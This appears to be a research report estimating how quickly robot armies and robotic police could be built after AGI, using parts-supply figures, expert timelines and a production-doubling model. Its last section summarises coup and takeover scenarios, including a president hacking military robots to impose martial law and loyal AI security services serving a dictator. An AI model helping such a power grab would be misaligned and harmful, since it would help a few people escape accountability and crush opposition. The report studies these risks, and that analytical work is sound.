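A gear reducer turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. An early Optimus design had 28 main joints, half driven through reducers and half through screws. A typical industrial arm has six joints, so the 600,000 arms and similar machines installed in 2025 used about 3.6 million precision reducers. Twelve million humanoids with 14 reducers each would need 168 million. Japanese companies long dominated the reducer business, and Chinese ones have been catching up.

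An army alone would need far fewer reducers. Making 1.3 million robots in one year would take 18 million, about five times what industrial robots use now. Designers could also use simpler planetary gears, as many cheap humanoids do, though they would lose some precision.

Planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull, may be harder to supply. They were a niche product before humanoids, and makers have to grind their threads very accurately. If a grinding machine finished one screw an hour and ran for 8,000 hours a year, making 168 million screws in a year would take 21,000 machines, and someone would have to build those first. Robots that drive every joint with a rotary motor don't need these screws, so a shortage would probably affect the first robot army's design more than its timing.

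Hands need many more parts. One tendon-driven hand uses 15 or 16 small motors, according to an executive quoted in Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026). Tesla considers the hand the hardest part of Optimus's hardware, partly because it uses custom gears and is difficult to make durable. Some military robots could use a fixed weapon or a simple gripper instead, but a robot that searches houses or handcuffs people needs something closer to a human hand.

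Suppliers of parts for robot hands may be able to grow quickly. Global Times describes a Chinese company that moved from vacuum-cleaner motors to car steering motors and now delivers small batches of motors for robot hands. Another, Jiangsu Leili, earned only 0.77% of its revenue from robot parts in the first half of 2026, though those sales had more than doubled in a year. Global Times is a state newspaper that promotes Chinese industry, but the low share of revenue is a believable sign of how much manufacturing could shift to robot parts if orders arrived.

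### Magnets, batteries and chips

Strong, light motors usually contain magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Common estimates are that a humanoid needs two to four kilograms of these magnets, and the world makes roughly 250,000 to 300,000 tonnes a year. Twelve million robots would therefore need about a tenth to a fifth of world output. That would leave fewer magnets for makers of electric cars and wind turbines, but a government could give robots priority.

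China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets. Without China's supply, the rest of the world would have only about 25,000 to 30,000 tonnes a year, roughly enough for 12 million robots at the lower estimate. An army of 1.3 million robots, at three kilograms each, would need only about 3,900 tonnes, which a country could stockpile.

Batteries look easier to supply. An early Optimus carried about 2.3 kilowatt-hours, so 12 million such packs would hold 28 gigawatt-hours, while the world makes well over 1,000 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year. Those 28 gigawatt-hours would be enough for about 460,000 electric cars at 60 kilowatt-hours each, slightly fewer cars than Tesla delivered in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla says battery supply still limits how fast it can increase vehicle production, so it might have to choose between cars and robots. Robots that work day and night may need two or three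 packs each. China makes most of the world's battery cells, though South Korea and Japan have large makers too.

Chips are harder to judge, because nobody knows how much computing power a robot needs on board. If each robot used one large chip and a wafer yielded 100 good ones, making 12 million robots a year would take 120,000 wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, can process about 17 million wafers a year. A robot soldier that had to fight without a connection might need ten chips, which would raise the total to 1.2 million wafers, about 7% of TSMC's capacity and a much larger share of its most advanced lines. Robot makers would then compete with AI data centres for chips.

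### How trade controls would divide the lag

According to IDC, Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers bought about 78%. Companies in all other countries together made perhaps 1,250. If output doubled every year everywhere, the United States would be more than four years behind China. The Fremont line could close most of this gap if it came anywhere near its planned capacity. China also installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, nine times as many as the United States, so it has far more engineers and technicians who are used to working with them.

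American robot makers also depend on Chinese parts. Global Times reports that a subsidiary of a Chinese heating-equipment company will supply load-bearing joint parts to a leading North American humanoid maker. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and for magnets containing them. Musk said soon afterwards that the rule had affected Optimus, and that Beijing wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use, which an American company building robot soldiers would struggle to give.

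New American magnet supply should help within a few years. MP Materials, a mining company backed by the Pentagon, plans to open another plant in 2028, which would bring its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. At three kilograms a robot, that would be enough for about 3 million humanoids a year if all the magnets went to robots. The United States could probably build a robot army with that supply, but not a million robots a month.

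China's weakness is chips. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them since 2022, and Chinese factories can't yet match TSMC's best chips. Chinese robots could use older chips, which draw more power and produce more heat for the same work, or rely more on data centres. Relying on data centres would be acceptable for a police robot in a city with good networks, but not for a robot soldier, because its connection could be jammed.

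## Estimates of a decade or more

Some of the longest estimates come from people who have watched useful robots spread slowly. The journalist Timothy B. Lee writes about self-driving cars and delivery robots in his newsletter Understanding AI. He debated Cotra, who works at METR, in Asterisk about when AI would become self-sufficient, needing no human labour. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

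A robot army wouldn't need that much automation, so two of Lee's other remarks are more useful here. He thinks AI could in theory run a whole society "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, with people wearing cameras and earpieces doing the physical work. He also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all of a human worker's abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

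Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robot bodies. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are of little use because their AI isn't good enough, and that inadequate AI was the main problem with self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply the right force, and a human body can work for decades. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs within days.

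Lee and Cotra also disagree about the last few percent of each job. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of the work, with a person nearby to do the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining tasks at about the same time, much as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing. If Lee is right, an army could still replace most of its soldiers, but it would not be fully automated.

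### When there would be a million robots

Lee's range ends at about 100 to 1,000 times as many robots as a large army needs. If the number of robots grows at a constant percentage rate, we can calculate when it would pass a million.

| Suitable robots at the start | Time to a million, if there are 100 million after 10–20 years | Time to a million, if there are a billion after 10–20 years |
|---|---|---|
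| 1 | 7.5–15 years | 7–13 years |
| 1,000 | 6–12 years | 5–10 years |
| 10,000 | 5–10 years | 4–8 years |

The bottom row is plausible if engineers can put the prototype's improvements into robots that factories already make. The top row fits better if the prototype needs new kinds of hands and motors. Growth would probably be slow for the first few years while companies make the robots reliable, which would push the date for a million robots later in each range.

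Lee assumes fast growth. To get from 10,000 robots to 100 million in 10 to 20 years, the stock has to double every 9 to 18 months, which is close to Forethought's estimate of about a year. Cotra asked him to imagine factories making 1,000 good robots one year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. On that path, they would make a million in total after ten years and 100 million after about seventeen, which is within Lee's range. He agreed that growth becomes fairly predictable once it starts, but he doesn't think it has started, because he doesn't think the current robots count.

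His reason is repair costs. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless to a business, but an army could tolerate more frequent repairs. If a million robots each needed an hour of repairs a week, 25,000 full-time mechanics could keep them running, and armies already employ a lot of mechanics. If each repair took a full day, the army would need about 200,000.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments grew fast in 2026, which is some evidence against him. But he also wanted to see robots become cheaper and easier to repair, and few of the new ones do physical labour. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if companies redesigned machines with bigger knobs. An army could redesign its own weapons this way, but it couldn't redesign the doors and stairs in an enemy city.

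### What roboticists say

Rodney Brooks gives longer times than Lee in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He has worked on robots and AI for 50 years, and a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He says a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware needs longer. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use.

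Brooks predicts that robot hands will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will be too unsafe to work close to people unless engineers invent new mechanical systems. Elsewhere, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over most human jobs within decades. He bases these timescales on research and deployment by people, so they are good evidence about a world without AGI. He doesn't estimate how much faster progress would be if millions of AI engineers worked on the problem.

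Hans Peter Brondmo ran Everyday Robots, a seven-year project that Google's parent company closed in 2023. He wrote that useful robots would take much longer than Silicon Valley believes, according to Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024).

Understanding AI (2026), an article based on interviews with many roboticists, concludes that humanoids will need "many years — maybe even decades" to overcome their problems. In late 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot doing 10 of 15 household tasks that a roboticist had set as a challenge, such as turning a sock inside out. The robot succeeded 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. It needed 176 demonstrations to learn the sock task.

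Learning has since become much faster, according to the companies. In August 2026 the startup Generalist said its model could learn a new task from one demonstration, and soon afterwards Skild AI claimed the same for tasks of up to ten minutes. The roboticist Ken Goldberg had told The Robot Report that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text used to train a language model, and that robots have far less data. If each robot collected one year of data per year, the 20,000 robots that Tesla hopes to have practising would take five years to collect 100,000 years of data. Robots may not need that much if they can learn from one example.

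Better AI would help less with the robots' hardware. Unitree's G1 can now work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes to cool down, so it is available for a third to three-fifths of the time. To keep 1.3 million such robots working at once, an army would need 2.2 to 3.9 million. Agility Robotics found that some of its robots fell over when they crouched, because a circuit board had flexed with use until a cable came loose. The Financial Times' *AI does not mean the robots are coming* argues that batteries, strength and working life are physical problems that even a revolution in AI won't eliminate.

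AGI could still help solve these problems, since designing a motor that stays cool is cognitive work. But someone has to build the new motor and run it until it fails. AI might find the cause of a loose cable within minutes, but only after a robot has walked long enough to loosen it.

### Driverless taxis

Almost everyone who expects slow progress mentions self-driving cars, which missed the deadlines companies set for them. In 2015 the head of Google's project, Chris Urmson, said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son never needed a driving licence. A year later Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and the president of Lyft predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years.

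| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Brooks attends a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich |
| 2007 | A contest run by the Pentagon's research agency makes self-driving cars look practical |
| 2012 | Brooks rides in Google's self-driving car on a Californian freeway |
| 2020 | Waymo, Google's sister company, opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
| October 2026 | Waymo has about 4,000 cars |
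| End of 2027 | Waymo plans to have 20,000 |

The fleet figures come from *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which cites a Semafor report based on unnamed sources. By September 2026, Waymo was operating in 13 American metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, but that its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

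It took about 33 years to get from the Munich car to a public service, and another six to reach 4,000 cars. Most of the first 33 years went into making the software reliable. Normal cars could already carry passengers, refuel and run for years, so nearly all that was missing was the AI. AGI by this report's definition should be able to drive, so those years are a poor guide to what would happen after it arrived.

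The years since 2020 are a better comparison. If Waymo meets its target, its fleet will be doubling about every six months. At that pace, it would have 1.3 million cars around the end of 2030, ten years after the first public rides. If the fleet doubled only once a year after 2027, it would reach that size around the end of 2033, after thirteen years. Both periods fall within the 4 to 15 years calculated from Lee's estimate, though they depend on a target that Waymo may miss.

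Waymo was still improving its software during those years, and it had to get permission to operate and find paying customers in each new city. A company has little reason to buy more taxis if the ones it has are often empty. A government that had AGI and wanted a robot army could avoid most of these delays. But it would have to design the robot, while Waymo could start with cars that other companies already made.

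Lee's other example is a simpler machine, the delivery robot made by Starship. Six years before the conversation, he saw these robots carrying lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee isn't sure why, but suggests that they need too much maintenance for a business with thin profit margins. An army doesn't need to make a profit, but it would have the same trouble with maintenance.

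Waymo's cars also still rely on people for some work. Brooks writes that one group of Waymo employees talks to passengers and another instructs confused cars, such as by telling them to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. AGI could take over the first two jobs, but a robot army would need other robots for physical jobs like the third.

### Electric motors and the speed of adoption

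*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that new AI methods can arrive suddenly but take decades to affect the economy, because companies first have to turn them into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. The essay doesn't forecast numbers of robots. Its main physical example is the self-driving car, which improved by driving, collecting data and driving again. A chess program can play and learn from millions of games in a few hours, but developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because crashes kill people.

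Narayanan and Kapoor also use the economist Paul David's history of electric power. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. An army that replaced soldiers with robots but changed nothing else might also gain little.

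Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI research goes. In remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan says it would hold even for AI that improved itself. But they don't accept the usual description of superintelligence, so they aren't really estimating how quickly it could build and organise an army.

The argument depends on how much AI must learn on the job. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a possible reply: AI that became extremely good at coding might develop general skills and need much less practice elsewhere. Cotra and Narayanan discuss this separately in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* and agree on what would count as evidence. Narayanan said it would count strongly against his view if AI could transfer what it learned in games to open-ended tasks, or if developers could build truly convincing simulations. The robots that learn from one demonstration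 are a small step in that direction.

Narayanan also predicted that the rest of the world would change gradually, whatever happened inside AI companies. Cotra answered that the most cautious hospitals and law firms may take a long time to adopt AI, but she worries about whoever adopts it first. Average adoption across an economy is a poor guide to how quickly the most determined government will act. Narayanan's prediction is therefore more convincing for civilian life, where millions of people decide separately whether to use a technology, than for an army, where a few officials can place an order for a million machines.

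### Forecasts of robot sales

People in this debate sometimes quote bank and consultancy figures for 2035 and 2050. In 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast that companies would ship 1.4 million humanoids in 2035, about as many as Bank of America now expects in 2030. Deloitte cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that humanoids could be a $5 trillion industry by 2050. Morgan Stanley associates that figure with roughly a billion robots in use.

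Deloitte's own near-term figures are cautious. It expects companies to ship 15,000 humanoids for industrial use in 2026, and yearly installations of ordinary industrial robots to reach a million in 2030. It gets the second figure by adding 100,000 a year, starting in 2027, to a base of 500,000, but that adds up to 900,000. That method doesn't account for AI that can do all cognitive work.

Most such forecasts assume that robots gradually get better and cheaper and that customers buy them when they pay for themselves. They don't start from AGI, so a forecast of a billion robots in 2050 doesn't imply that AGI would need 24 years to produce them. They are more useful for estimating how many robots factories could already make when AGI arrives. If Goldman Sachs is right and AGI arrives in 2035, factories will already be making enough humanoids each year to match the number of active-duty American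 troops. A robot force of that size could then take about a year to build, provided the robots were suitable and the government could buy them all.

### Would AGI remove the causes of delay?

People who expect a short lag say past technologies spread slowly for reasons that AGI would remove. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would probably delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. AI companies like new technology and face little regulation, and if a supplier automated too slowly, they could try to do its work themselves. She also expects earlier AI to have automated much of the supply chain by then, so companies could install the newest systems quickly.

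This is a reasonable argument about AI companies and chip factories, but it applies less well to armies, which buy slowly and want proof that a weapon works. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that after AI surpasses people at AI research, automating the production of AI would mainly require deploying AI widely and building enough machines for it to control. She expects every country to depend on an entirely automated military by the time human involvement only hinders that production. But Lee thinks building enough machines takes 10 to 20 years.

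Military rivalry could shorten that step. A podcast summary from Forethought suggests that a country with twice its rival's GDP might gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. If leaders believed this, they would probably pay for robots long before the robots made commercial sense, and waive the rules that slowed Waymo. Binder thinks slow adoption only delays growth.

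Brooks's example of fast growth in a complex technology is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches grew 38% a year for eight years, to 582. At that rate, an army would take about 13 years to go from 20,000 robots to 1.28 million. But even Brooks accepts that very bad events sometimes speed technology up. Germany launched 3,172 armed V-2 rockets in the last eight months of the Second World War, more than five times the Falcon 9 total. A V-2 only had to work once, though, which made it much easier to mass-produce than a robot that has to walk every day for years.

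AGI and a determined government could therefore remove much of the delay behind the longer estimates. AI could learn from fewer examples and handle unusual situations, and the government could fund the work, issue permits and commit to buying the robots. Testing how long parts last would be harder to speed up, because running ten thousand robots at once doesn't make any of them age faster. Engineers can run a knee joint day and night or overload it to make it fail sooner, but they may still miss faults that appear only after a year of mud, cold and rough handling.

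If AI and government pressure halved the times calculated from Lee's estimate, a million robots would exist two to eight years after the first good prototype. The halving is a guess that Lee hasn't endorsed. The lag after AGI would be longer if the prototype came after AGI, and shorter if it came before.

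## Which assumptions move the date most

Lee and Forethought expect robots to multiply at a similar pace. People who agree on that pace can still disagree by many years about when a robot army could exist, because the date also depends on how many robots factories make at the start, how many of those go to the army, and how long design and testing take.

The calculations below change these assumptions one at a time. They are this report's own arithmetic, not a published forecast.

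### The model

Suppose that factories make robots at a rate of *P* a year when the build-up begins, and that this rate doubles every *d* years. The time they need to reach a higher rate *R* is

*d* × log₂(*R* ÷ *P*).

Increasing production from 50,000 robots a year to 12 million (a million a month) requires 7.9 doublings. That takes nearly eight years if production doubles every year, and nearly four if it doubles every six months.

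The size of an army depends on the total number of robots made, not on the yearly rate. After *t* years, factories have made

(*P* × *d* ÷ 0.693) × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1)

robots. The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and it allows for production rising throughout each year. Factories that start at 50,000 a year and double their rate in twelve months make about 72,000 robots in that time.

In the central case, production starts at 50,000 robots a year, a little below the current pace of humanoid shipments, and doubles every year. The case assumes that every robot is good enough for the job, goes to the army or police, and never wears out. Building a force of one million then takes 3.9 years. This is a reference point, not a best guess, since almost no current humanoid could do a soldier's job.

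The table lists the assumptions by how far they move the date of that first million. All times are in years.

| Assumption | Central case | Changed to | Force of a million robots | A million robots a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Starting production | 50,000 a year | 10,000 a year | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| | | 2 million a year | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Doubling time of production | 1 year | 6 months | 2.4 | 4.0 |
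| | | 2 years | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| Share going to security forces | 100% | 10% | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Design and testing | No delay | 2 years, factories wait | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| | | 2 years, factories keep expanding | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| Scarce part | No limit | Enough for 250,000 robots a year | 5.2 | Never, while the limit lasts |
| Average working life | Unlimited | 1 year | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Acceleration | None | Growth rate doubles after every three doublings | 3.7 | 5.0 |

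The order of the assumptions depends partly on the range used for each. In the table, starting production varies 200-fold, while the doubling time varies only fourfold. But these ranges roughly match how much people disagree about each assumption.

### The first million depends most on starting production

If factories already make 2 million suitable robots a year, building a force of a million takes about five months whether production doubles every six months, every year or every two years, because the force is complete before growth adds much. If production starts at 50,000 a year, the same doubling times lead to 2.4, 3.9 and 6.0 years.

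A government could get robots at a rate of 2 million a year from the day AGI arrived only if companies had already built or converted the plants. About a sixth of American car-making capacity would be enough, assuming a plant could make one robot in place of each car. If conversion began when AGI arrived and took 23 months, the wartime average for car engine plants, the first million robots would take a little over two years. With the fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027*, the first million would take about ten months. Both figures assume the plants make nothing until conversion is finished and then reach full speed at once.

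Shipments can also understate what existing factories could make. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Agility Robotics expected to ship hundreds of its Digit robots in 2025, but its Oregon factory could build more than 10,000 a year. If the whole industry could make ten times what it ships, the central case would fall from 3.9 years to about 1.3. One company is weak evidence of spare capacity across the industry, and Agility's suppliers might not have been able to supply enough parts to run its factory at full capacity.

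The lag also depends on when AGI arrives, because that date determines the starting rate of production. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) fits a growth curve to a market scenario in which the world has a billion humanoids by 2050. The curve gives about 626,000 humanoids in 2030 and 13 million in 2035. Its slope implies growth of about 400,000 a year in 2030 and 7 million a year in 2035. If production started at those rates when AGI arrived and doubled every year, making another million humanoids would take nearly a year and a half if AGI arrived in 2030, but less than two months if it arrived in 2035.

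These numbers make the curve look more reliable than it is. Zaccone and his co-authors took the timing from an American scenario and scaled it up to the world, and they warn that the points between 2025 and 2050 are not independent forecasts. Still, five years of ordinary commercial growth can plausibly shorten the lag by more than a year.

### A million a month depends most on the doubling time

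In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month between 12 and 17 months after AGI, depending on the starting milestone. Reaching that rate from 50,000 a year would require production to double every 1.5 to 2.2 months. The scenario's doubling time for a self-sufficient robot economy is about a year, and at that pace the same growth would take nearly eight years. The date therefore depends on factory conversion, and a reader could accept the one-year doubling time without accepting the date.

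The scenario's broad definition of a robot makes the task easier. Factories already make about 900,000 professional robots of all kinds each year, and production would need to double from that level only every three to four and a half months.

80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*, by Todd, also suggests that conversion could be fast. It says converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years, but that this could take much longer. If "a billion robots" means a billion a year, production would have to double about every four months from today's level.

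Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the scale-up two to ten times faster than past ones. American aircraft production doubled about once a year in the Second World War, so his range would mean a doubling every five weeks to six months. Reaching a million robots a month would then take between nine months and four years. A fivefold speed-up gives 19 months, slightly later than the *AI 2027* date.

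In a LessWrong comment on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Kokotajlo considered the same problem without superintelligence. He imagined countries wanting humanoids as badly as they wanted weapons in the war. He thought combat aircraft production had risen about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year, and he guessed that humanoid production might grow about tenfold a year.

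How long this growth lasts greatly affects when production reaches a million robots a month, but has little effect on when the first million are built. If production kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach a million a month in 2.4 years. If it followed the wartime pattern and slowed to one doubling a year after the first tenfold rise, it would take about six years. The first million robots would take 1.7 years on the faster path and two to three on the slower one. By Kokotajlo's numbers, which he called wild guesses, a short burst of conversion could supply an army even if it couldn't sustain an industrial explosion.

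### How many robots go to the army

In the model, giving the security forces a tenth of the robots has the same effect as starting with a tenth of the production. Ten million robots must then be built for the security forces to have a million, which takes 7.1 years, compared with 3.9 if they get every robot. If they get half, it takes 4.8 years.

This assumes that production grows at the same speed wherever the robots go. That could be roughly true if people build the factories and outside investors pay for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that outside capital could let robots multiply faster than they could pay for themselves, until construction speed became the limit.

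If robots must build the next factories, each robot sent to the army slows growth. Suppose production doubles every year when all robots work in industry, and the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of robots sent to the army.

| Share of new robots going to security forces | Years to a force of a million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 7.2 |
| 50% | 7.8 |
| 90% | 13 |
| 100% | 20 |

The share the government takes then hardly affects the date between 10% and 50%. A government that takes more gets more robots now but has fewer factories later, and these effects nearly cancel. Taking everything is the slowest policy, because production never rises above 50,000 robots a year.

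A government could reach a million robot soldiers sooner by changing the share over time. If it put every robot into industry for 3.8 years and then sent all new ones to the army, it would have its million after 5.2 years. But it would have no robot soldiers for the first 3.8 years. A country that expected an attack within three years would probably accept a slower build-up so that it had some robot soldiers when the attack came.

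Part 2 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* models a fully automated part of the economy that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of GDP each year as investment from the rest of the economy. With a larger share, the automated part reaches a given size sooner, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. If it starts from nothing, doubling the share makes it twice as large at every date, so it reaches any given size up to one doubling time sooner. At Binder's central doubling time of 1.2 years, investing 10% of GDP instead of 1% would bring the date forward by at most about four years.

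### Growth that speeds up

Forethought expects robot production to grow faster as manufacturers gain experience. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of production. The first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the last two about three months each. Production would reach a million robots a month in five years, instead of nearly eight at a constant one doubling a year. If growth sped up smoothly instead of in steps, reaching that level would take 3.6 years.

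The first million robots would arrive only a little sooner with smooth acceleration, after 3.0 years instead of 3.7 with stepped acceleration. In the stepped version, factories make the first half-million before growth speeds up. An army built early in the industrial explosion therefore benefits little from the faster growth that comes later.

Forethought considers one to five doublings likely, and the second result varies greatly across that range. Production would take 6.5 years to reach a million a month if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, and two years if it doubled after every one. In the two-year case, production would by then be doubling every three days, and nobody could build factories that quickly. Experience curves from ordinary industries are a reasonable guide only to the first few doublings.

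### Delays, shortages and wear

A two-year delay for design and testing pushes the date back two years if factories wait for the finished design. It adds only about three months if they keep expanding by making other robots and can then switch to the new design without stopping production, because by the end of the delay they are making 200,000 robots a year instead of 50,000.

Even a five-year delay, at the long end of what new weapons took in the Second World War, would then put the first million robots at 5.5 years, because the factories could make them all in the last six months. Governments and companies therefore have a strong reason to build flexible factories before they know exactly what the robots will look like.

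The delay matters more as factories get faster. If factories could make 2 million robots a year from the start, a two-year delay would raise the time to reach a million from five months to nearly two and a half years. Even faster factories would then barely help, and shortening the time would require better designs and quicker tests.

Construction adds a delay to every round of expansion rather than only once, because each round needs new buildings. Binder notes in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that construction lags matter more as growth gets faster, and the earlier calculation from Forethought's factory figures shows the same pattern.

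A parts shortage matters only if it limits production below what the army would otherwise receive. New industrial robots use enough precision gear reducers each year to supply about 250,000 humanoids, at 14 per humanoid. If humanoid makers could get only that many, production would reach the limit after 2.3 years and the first million humanoids would take 5.2 years. A limit above about 740,000 humanoids a year would make no difference, because factories would finish the force before reaching it. A limit of 100,000 a year would push the date past ten years.

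Shortages also delay a robot army much more if the army gets only a small share of the robots. If production is limited to 250,000 robots a year and security forces get a tenth of them, they would need about 41 years to get a million. No determined government would accept that, so in a real shortage it would probably take most of the robots or choose a design that uses fewer of the scarce parts.

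The length of a shortage is harder to predict than its initial severity. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026) reports that American factories don't make the actuators that move a humanoid's joints, and that the effort to expand American drone production, which began in 2020, is still unfinished. If foreign suppliers stopped selling actuators, the United States might have to wait for new plants before it could make many humanoids. AGI could shorten that wait, but the drone effort suggests that money alone might not.

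Wear has a smaller effect during a fast build-up. If robots lasted five years on average, the first million would take 4.2 years instead of 3.9. If they lasted one year, because of hard use or enemy fire, it would take 5.1 years. The effect is larger once the build-up ends, since maintaining a force of a million robots that each lasted a year would require about a million replacements annually.

### Why the effects don't simply add up

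Changing one assumption at a time understates how far apart the dates can be. In the central case, the first million takes 3.9 years. Starting at 10,000 a year adds 2.2 years, a two-year doubling time adds 2.1, a 10% share adds 3.2, and an idle two-year delay adds 2. Adding these to the central case gives a little over 13 years, but if all four are true at once, the first million takes nearly 19.

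A low starting point and a small share both require more doublings, and slow growth makes each doubling take longer. A tenfold smaller share adds at most 3.3 doublings, which take about three years when production doubles annually and about six when it doubles every two years.

One assumption can also make another irrelevant. If car plants can be converted quickly to build robots, the date of the first army depends little on self-replicating factories. Doubling times, experience curves and construction delays become important if conversion fails.

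### A published analysis with the opposite ranking

Zaccone and his co-authors also tested which assumptions mattered most for a much more distant target, having as many humanoids as people by 2100. They tried 4,096 combinations of five uncertain inputs and calculated for each how many new robots an existing robot would have to help produce each year to reach the target. The median was 0.18, or about one new robot every five and a half years.

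They then used a rank correlation to measure how closely each input tracked the answer. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean a weak relationship.

| Input | Range tested | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average working life of a robot | 5 to 20 years | −0.68 |
| Year when robots begin to make robots | 2030 to 2050 | −0.45 |
| Change in each robot's productivity as the stock grows | −0.10 to 0.10 (feedback parameter) | −0.44 |
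| Number of humanoids in 2050 on the market path | 300 million to 2 billion | −0.12 |
| Number of humanoids in 2025 | 1,000 to 100,000 | −0.09 |

Working life comes first here but near the bottom of this section's ranking, mostly because the time spans differ. A robot that lasts ten years needs replacing several times between 2050 and 2100. In the central case above, more than half of the first million robots would be less than a year old when the force was complete, so few would have worn out.

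The number of humanoids in 2025 seems to matter very little, because Zaccone and his co-authors set the 2050 number separately, so the 2025 number changes only the path between them. It therefore gives little reason not to put starting production first. Their result for the year when robots begin to make robots fits the ranking here better. A later start makes the target easier to reach, even though it leaves less time before 2100, because ordinary factories have by then built enough additional robots to more than make up for the lost years.

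Binder tests a different set of assumptions, such as the cost of robots and how intensively plants run. Most of his variations leave the doubling time between 11 months and about two years, which in this model means the first million takes 3.7 to 6 years. This range covers only one of the assumptions in the first table.

### Which assumptions the data constrain

Current production of humanoid robots is the best-measured input. Counts for 2025 range from about 7,000 to 18,000, a gap of 1.4 doublings. If production doubles annually, that gap could move a date by at most about a year and a half. The number of those robots that could patrol or fight is much less certain, and probably close to zero.

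There is decent historical evidence about doubling times. Epoch AI's study of past surges in demand implies that robot production would double every 5 to 16 months, depending on the type of robot. Starting from 50,000 robots a year, that would produce a force of a million in 2.1 to 4.7 years and raise output to a million robots a month in 3.3 to 10.5 years. Reaching that output takes about eight doublings, and most of the past surges didn't last that long, though none of them had AGI to manage it.

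The evidence for the other assumptions is weaker. Past weapons programmes give a rough idea of design times, and experience curves from other industries give a rough idea of acceleration. Companies publish little about how long humanoids last in hard use. The share going to security forces is a political choice, so factory data can't determine it.

The most useful new evidence would be about converting car plants to make humanoids, because conversion affects initial production and nobody has yet done it at full scale. Tesla's Fremont line is the closest test. If it reached Musk's target of 20,000 robots a week and production kept doubling every year, that factory could make a million robots in about nine months. If it were still making a few hundred a week at the end of 2027, dates that depend on rapid conversion would look much less plausible, unless AGI could fix the problem.

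## Would robotic police arrive with robot armies

Most published estimates of the lag after AGI are about robot soldiers, weapons or robots in general. Factories could probably make robotic police at about the same time as robot soldiers, but governments may deploy the two at different times.

### Who mentions robotic police

Aschenbrenner writes that "millions of AI-controlled robotic law enforcement agents" could police a dictator's people, while loyal AIs checked every citizen for dissent. He treats the robotic army and police as one system that a single leader could program to obey, ending the risk of coups and popular revolts. He gives no date for such a system. His prediction of "within a matter of years" is about how soon superintelligence would leave older militaries hopelessly outclassed, which could happen through hacking or drone swarms, without robots patrolling the streets.

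In two of the illustrative stories in Forethought's coup report, robots are used against a country's own people. A president hacks military robots and uses some of them to impose martial law, and a chief executive uses small drones to patrol the capital and crush opposition. Forethought also points out that governments rarely enforce some laws because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce those laws only against opponents. AI would mostly be doing the work of investigators and lawyers, so this could begin soon after AGI, before there were many robots. The report gives no date for robotic police.

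In *AI 2027*, most of the new robots do industrial work, and America and China build the military ones to use against each other. *AI 2027* says in an appendix that a dictator who had already seized power could get a "fully loyal AI security service", but gives no date. L Rudolf L's scenario comes closest to giving separate dates for robot armies and robotic police. It has robot soldiers by 2034 and police drones by the mid-2030s, but no robots that arrest people.

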